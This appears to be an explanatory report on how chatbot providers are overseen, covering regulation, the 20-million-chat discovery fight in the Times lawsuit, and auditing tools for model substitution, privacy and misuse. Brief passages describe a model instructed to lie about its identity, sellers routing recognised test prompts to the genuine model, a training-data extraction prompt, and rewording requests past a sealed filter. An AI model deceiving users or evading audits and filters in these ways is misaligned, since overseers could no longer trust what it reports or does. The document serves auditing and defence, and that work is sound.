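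Neither process is designed to inform users. Federal law exempts documents from freedom-of-information requests if the FTC compelled a company to hand them over, and an investigation that ends without a case may leave almost no public record. If the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement, it publishes its allegations. A trial would make more of the evidence public, but companies often settle to avoid one, and judges can seal trade secrets.

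An agency that can demand a company's private messages could also use that power to punish companies the government dislikes. The FTC would be easier to trust if it later published which companies it had investigated, why, and what it had found, even when it took no action.

### Plans for the public, incidents for governments

Providers' new duties are to the public as well as to governments. Every instrument in the first table gives the public some information, and AB 2013 makes public everything it requires providers to disclose. Published information also reaches people in other jurisdictions more easily than a confidential report does. The woman in Ohio can read a safety framework that OpenAI publishes because of California law, although her own state has no such requirement.

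The public and the authorities receive different kinds of information. Published documents mostly describe what a model is for and how the company plans to keep it safe. Companies report what went wrong to the AI Office, the Office of Emergency Services or the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act's redacted audit reports would be a partial exception, because the public could learn from them whether a company had followed its plan.

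Hardly any of these requirements concern the individual user. The EU AI Act makes providers tell people that they are talking to a machine when this isn't obvious. But none of the six instruments entitles the woman in Ohio to know who read her question about the lump in her neck, whether it went into a training set or whether the company reported her to the police. Her rights to a copy of her data come from older privacy laws or the company's own policy. Lawmakers wrote most of the new rules to prevent mass casualties, so a provider could comply with all of them and still be careless with its users' secrets.

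SB 53 requires California to accept incident reports from the public, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Neither entitles a user who reports something dangerous to hear what officials did about it.

Overseers have few duties to report on themselves. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies, so a ChatGPT user couldn't tell from it how many incidents OpenAI was responsible for. New York's new office must also report every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditors would examine each year whether the people who audit AI companies remain independent of those companies. The White House has announced nothing comparable for its framework or its accord.

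Governments have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since companies may report more if their reports stay confidential. The Canary Institute describes how American aviation separates confidential reporting from public investigation. People who promptly report a near miss in confidence usually escape punishment. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings. The AI laws and the FRONTIER Act set up similar channels for confidential reports, but none creates a public investigator like the Board.

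The United States had a board for investigating computer security failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board, from 2022 to January 2025. It published a detailed account of how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board had no subpoena power and was created by executive order, not by law. The government dissolved it with a memo while it was still investigating a breach of American telephone networks. The White House testing framework also rests on an executive order, so the current president or a later one could withdraw it just as easily. People who have never seen the framework's terms would then find it hard to tell what had been lost.

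## Checking providers without exposing users

Outsiders often can't check what a chatbot did without reading what its users wrote. This led to a long dispute in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, and a court made the company hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the case.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them. OpenAI says the training is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. To find out how often ChatGPT repeats articles, someone has to examine its past answers, which OpenAI stores alongside its users' questions.

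### The order for 20 million chats

The Times at first wanted 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by the Times and the other publishers in the case, says they accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample for chats involving the publishers instead of producing all of it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample once it had removed details that could identify users.

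OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. Judge Wang disagreed, because chats that contain no copied article can still be relevant to whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

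OpenAI protected users mainly by removing or masking personal information and by using access controls to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. Neither measure makes a chat fully anonymous, because a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can together identify someone.

The first safeguard also made the evidence much less useful. When OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, its software had made over 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang put this at more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

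They also say that OpenAI replaced over a million chats in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These replacements make up more than 8% of the sample. If the missing chats differed from their replacements, the sample could misrepresent how often ChatGPT repeats articles, and the publishers could not easily tell.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had already removed personal details from 78 million chats while it was arguing over the 20 million logs. In August 2025 an OpenAI employee had told the court that doing this for 20 million would take three to four weeks. OpenAI later said the publishers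 had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025.

*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. They want the court to bar the company from relying on the 20 million chats. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce that sample. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had also not decided by 2 November whether the copying was fair use.

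OpenAI notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit, so other courts will probably have to weigh users' privacy against the need for evidence.

### Requests, donations and flaw reports

Users can check some things about a provider without exposing anyone else. Under the GDPR, a person in the EU can ask a company for a free copy of her data. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it intends to keep it. It normally has a month to answer, or three months if the request is complex.

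The copy goes to the user, so she can decide whether anyone else sees it. The studies of ChatGPT's memories relied on people who made such requests and donated the results. Donation has two drawbacks as a form of oversight. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and a person who donates her chats may also reveal her husband's illness or a friend's debts.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might argue that collecting chats for research is such a purpose. Unless the law clearly protected data donation, the change could block one of the few ways to study a chatbot without the company's permission.

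People who find a fault in a model have less protection than people who ask a provider for their own data, because the provider may treat their testing as misuse. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. A less experienced user who found the same fault might have had her account closed, or kept quiet for fear of it.

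*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adopting more of the procedures that software companies use for security flaws. Anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard report, making the problem easier for the provider to reproduce. Providers would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only security problems, and promise not to take legal action against people who followed agreed rules. A central body would pass reports on to other providers, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

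An earlier proposal by Longpre and others also asked providers not to suspend the accounts of researchers acting in good faith. Users would need both protections, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer log in. But a provider can withdraw a voluntary promise, and only a law could guarantee that a prosecutor or another company won't take action.

### Testing which model answers

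Software developers usually pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, and use it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Because they get only text back, a dishonest seller could advertise an expensive model and use a cheaper one.

Asking the model its name doesn't help much, since the seller can instruct it to give a false one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also trained software to tell the writing of several models from that of their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. It was right about half the time, no better than chance.

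Statistical tests do better by comparing many answers with those of the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed in pattern from those of the original models. Each check cost less than a dollar. A mismatch isn't proof of fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model or set it up badly. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, which passed every test.

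*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the seller uses the genuine model for most requests and a substitute for the rest. Its test measures how unlikely each answer would be if the genuine model had written it.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and saves one answer to each. She then runs the genuine model on her own computer and uses it to calculate how likely it would have been to choose each successive word in the answer. Unlikely words add more to the answer's total surprise. The score for the whole answer is

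z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose the genuine model's answers to a prompt have an average surprise of 40, with a standard deviation of 5. An answer with a surprise of 58 scores (58 − 40) ÷ 5 = 3.6. The test counts any answer that scores above 3 as suspicious.

Honest sellers also differ in how they run the same model. Many change its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and this shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores roughly cancel out, then counts the suspicious answers. To set the limit for that count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine models under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with settings like an ordinary user's, the limit was five in 200.

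If a seller of that model secretly used a substitute for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute. The test would catch the seller if six or more answers scored above 3. How often the test caught the seller depended greatly on the substitute.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Chance of detection if it writes 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
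| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Using 400 prompts instead of 200 raised the 69% in the third row to 93%, but did not change the last row. A provider that secretly used the previous model could therefore go undetected by this test.

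None of the 17 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B triggered a false alarm in more than 0.2% of simulated tests with these settings. The highest false alarm rate for any honest service was 6.9%, for a seller of Google's Gemma model.

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms matters if most sellers are honest. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 services that offer Gemma, and 50 of them cheat in a way that the test always detects. If all 950 honest ones set off false alarms as often as the worst in the study, the auditor would accuse about 66 honest sellers along with the 50 cheats. Testing the accused again with new prompts would reduce the 66 to about five. Retesting wouldn't help a seller that openly adds its own instructions to every request, because the test flagged one such service 99% of the time.

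A test of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents and needs a few minutes on a powerful chip. But the auditor needs the genuine model's weights, so the method works only for models that anyone can download, and a ChatGPT user can't use it to check OpenAI.

Someone who suspects that an unofficial reseller isn't providing the closed model it advertises can compare its answers with those from the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for three resellers that get around regional restrictions. Of the 24 services they checked, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84% of the time through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Researchers had used this kind of reseller for 187 academic papers, so some published findings about famous models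 may describe different models.

A seller who recognises a test can also cheat by sending the test requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed prompts make this easier. Mei and colleagues took some of their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, so donated chats can also supply auditors with test prompts.

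### Seeing who has read a chat

None of these methods lets a user see who has read her conversations. No major provider seems to offer chatbot users an access log, and apparently no one has publicly proposed in detail that providers should. Dorri and Zwick come closest, but in their proposal independent auditors, not users, would check the log of who had accessed a company's stored memories.

EU law may already give users part of the answer. The *Pankki S* ruling suggests they could ask when and why a provider's employees consulted their data. In another 2023 case, about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can usually learn which organisations have received their data, so users could probably ask for the names of outside companies whose staff review chats. But they would have to send a request and wait, whereas Norwegians can look up their tax log within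 the hour.

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A log could show each of them whether anyone had read their chats. Without one, they may have to get that information through the courts, as the Times did. A log wouldn't settle whether they had consented to the review.

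### Grouping chats before people see them

Engineers have developed several ways to answer questions about a service without letting people read the chats or inspect the model, and these methods differ in what they protect.

| Tool | What it can show | Who can check it | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped summaries | How people use a model | Mainly the provider | That the provider included the right chats and reported the results honestly |
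| Secure hardware | Which software handles a request | The user's device, with help from outside researchers | The chip maker, the physical security of the servers and the software itself |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a secret model produced an answer, or has a stated property | Anyone with the proof | The proof software, and that the provider uses the same model for everyone |

Anthropic's Clio is the best-known system for grouping chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). They wanted to learn how people used Claude without having employees read conversations. A language model first writes a short description of each chat, leaving out private details. Other software groups similar descriptions, and a language model gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards groups with too few people or chats. Another model checks the remaining summaries for private information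 before employees see them.

Suppose 4,000 people ask Claude about lumps in their necks. An analyst might see a group called "asking whether a symptom needs a doctor" and its size, but none of the questions. If only three people asked about a rare disease, Clio would leave out the group, because even a summary might reveal who they were.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 made-up conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio assigned about 94% to the correct topic. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $50, so a provider could afford to regularly publish figures on, for example, how often people seek medical advice or form an emotional attachment to a chatbot.

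Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, which they sometimes fail to do. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, describes a similar system with a stronger guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds random noise so that the published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. In the simplest version, one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a setting. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance without a particular conversation would have at most about an 11% chance with it. Lower values of ε protect people better, but the extra noise hides small groups, including some that an overseer might care about.

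Clio gives outsiders little reason to trust a provider they already distrust. OpenAI could use a similar tool to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles, without showing the Times any chats. But the Times accuses OpenAI of deleting logs and misdescribing its ability to search them, so it would be unlikely to accept OpenAI's own count. An embedded evaluator could choose the question, watch the analysis run and check a small sample by hand. A few people would then read some users' chats, but the sample would be far smaller than 20 million chats.

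### Servers that can prove what they run

Secure hardware protects the user while the provider processes her request. It keeps data in a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone, such as summarising a long document.

Before Apple uses a version of its server software, it puts the software's fingerprint in a public log. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't secretly remove them. In a step called attestation, each server's hardware measures the running software at startup and signs a statement containing its fingerprint, using a key that is supposed never to leave the chip.

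The iPhone compares the signed fingerprint with the public log. If they match, it encrypts the user's request so that only servers the phone has checked can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The server is designed to delete the request after answering, and it has no remote login that would let an engineer look inside.

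Attestation shows only that the server runs the listed software. Somebody has to examine that software to find out whether it secretly copies requests. Apple therefore publishes it for researchers to inspect and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. Ordinary users rely on these researchers much as they would on an auditor, but the researchers need no permission to start and can publish what they find.

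Google and Meta announced similar systems in 2025, Google for some AI features on its phones and Meta for WhatsApp. Zhu and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for a company that sells such services, found that running a model this way added less than 7% overhead for typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chip. Redesigning a service so that engineers can maintain it without seeing the data is probably a bigger obstacle than the slowdown.

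Secure hardware can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such keys could fake an attestation. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals don't have but the data centre's owner does. Secure hardware therefore protects users better from hackers and curious employees than from a provider determined to cheat.

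Attestation could cover which model a service runs, as well as privacy. Cai and colleagues think this use is promising, provided that sellers adopt the hardware. A server could include a fingerprint of the model's weights in its signed statement, so users would no longer need to infer a substitution from strange answers.

It could also make an access log harder to falsify. If the server's software let an employee open a chat only after adding an entry to a log that the user could read, the provider would have to break the hardware or get different software past the researchers to hide a visit. This would address much of the problem that a company can leave things out of a log it writes itself.

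### Proofs about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A provider could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights.

For example, suppose a very small model has two secret weights, a and b, and multiplies each input by a and then adds b. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. A user sends the number 3 and gets back 11. Many pairs would give that answer, such as 2 and 5 or 3 and 2. The provider's proof shows that the committed pair is one of them without revealing which. If the provider had switched to a pair that gave a different answer from the committed pair's, it could not have produced a valid proof.

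Real models have billions of weights, so the calculation is enormous. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, so a user could easily download and check it. But at 15 minutes each, one machine could produce only 96 proofs a day.

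A provider wouldn't have to prove every answer. Suppose it had to sign each answer when it sent it, and an overseer later chose 50 at random and demanded proofs. If 10% of all answers had come from a substitute model, the overseer would have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, chance of catching at least one. Proving the 50 answers would take about 12 hours of computing at zkLLM's speed, and longer for the largest models.

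Proofs can also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Weights* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that commits to both its training data and its weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. The provider can later prove its answers to questions about the data, such as whether it includes a certain copyrighted work. Such a proof might have helped the Times, which spent years asking what was in OpenAI's training data. But the method has worked only on models far smaller than ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have needed to make its commitments at the start.

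Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the user, but they don't hide the user's question from the provider. They also prove only claims that someone has expressed as a calculation. For example, a provider could prove that its model scored 95% on a safety test, but not that the test measures safety well. A user who checked a proof about one model would also still need some assurance that the provider was giving other users the same model.

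### Catching misuse without reading

If ChatGPT had worked like Private Cloud Compute from the start, OpenAI would have had no stored chats to hand over, and the Times would have had no record of ChatGPT's answers to its users. A service that keeps no chats protects people from the provider, the police and other people's lawyers, but it also removes evidence about the provider.

Deleting requests once they are answered also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the pattern appeared only when it compared many of them. For this kind of safety work, authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts, which they can't do in the version of Clio used for general research. Anthropic's accusations about distillation also relied on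 comparing activity across thousands of accounts. A provider that deleted every request after answering could not have made these comparisons in the same way.

One compromise is to run a filter inside the sealed server and release a chat to human reviewers only if the filter finds signs of serious danger. Users could read the rule for releasing chats in the published software, and researchers could check that chats couldn't leave the server any other way. But criminals could also read the rule and reword their requests until they got past it. The provider would also find it harder to improve the filter, because it would never see the dangerous chats the filter missed.

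Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and one in 100,000, or 10,000 in total, is seriously dangerous. A filter that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations would flag about 9,900 dangerous conversations and a million harmless ones. The provider could have people read all the flagged conversations, about 99% of which would be harmless, or it could act on the filter's results alone and suspend or report a great many people who had done nothing wrong.
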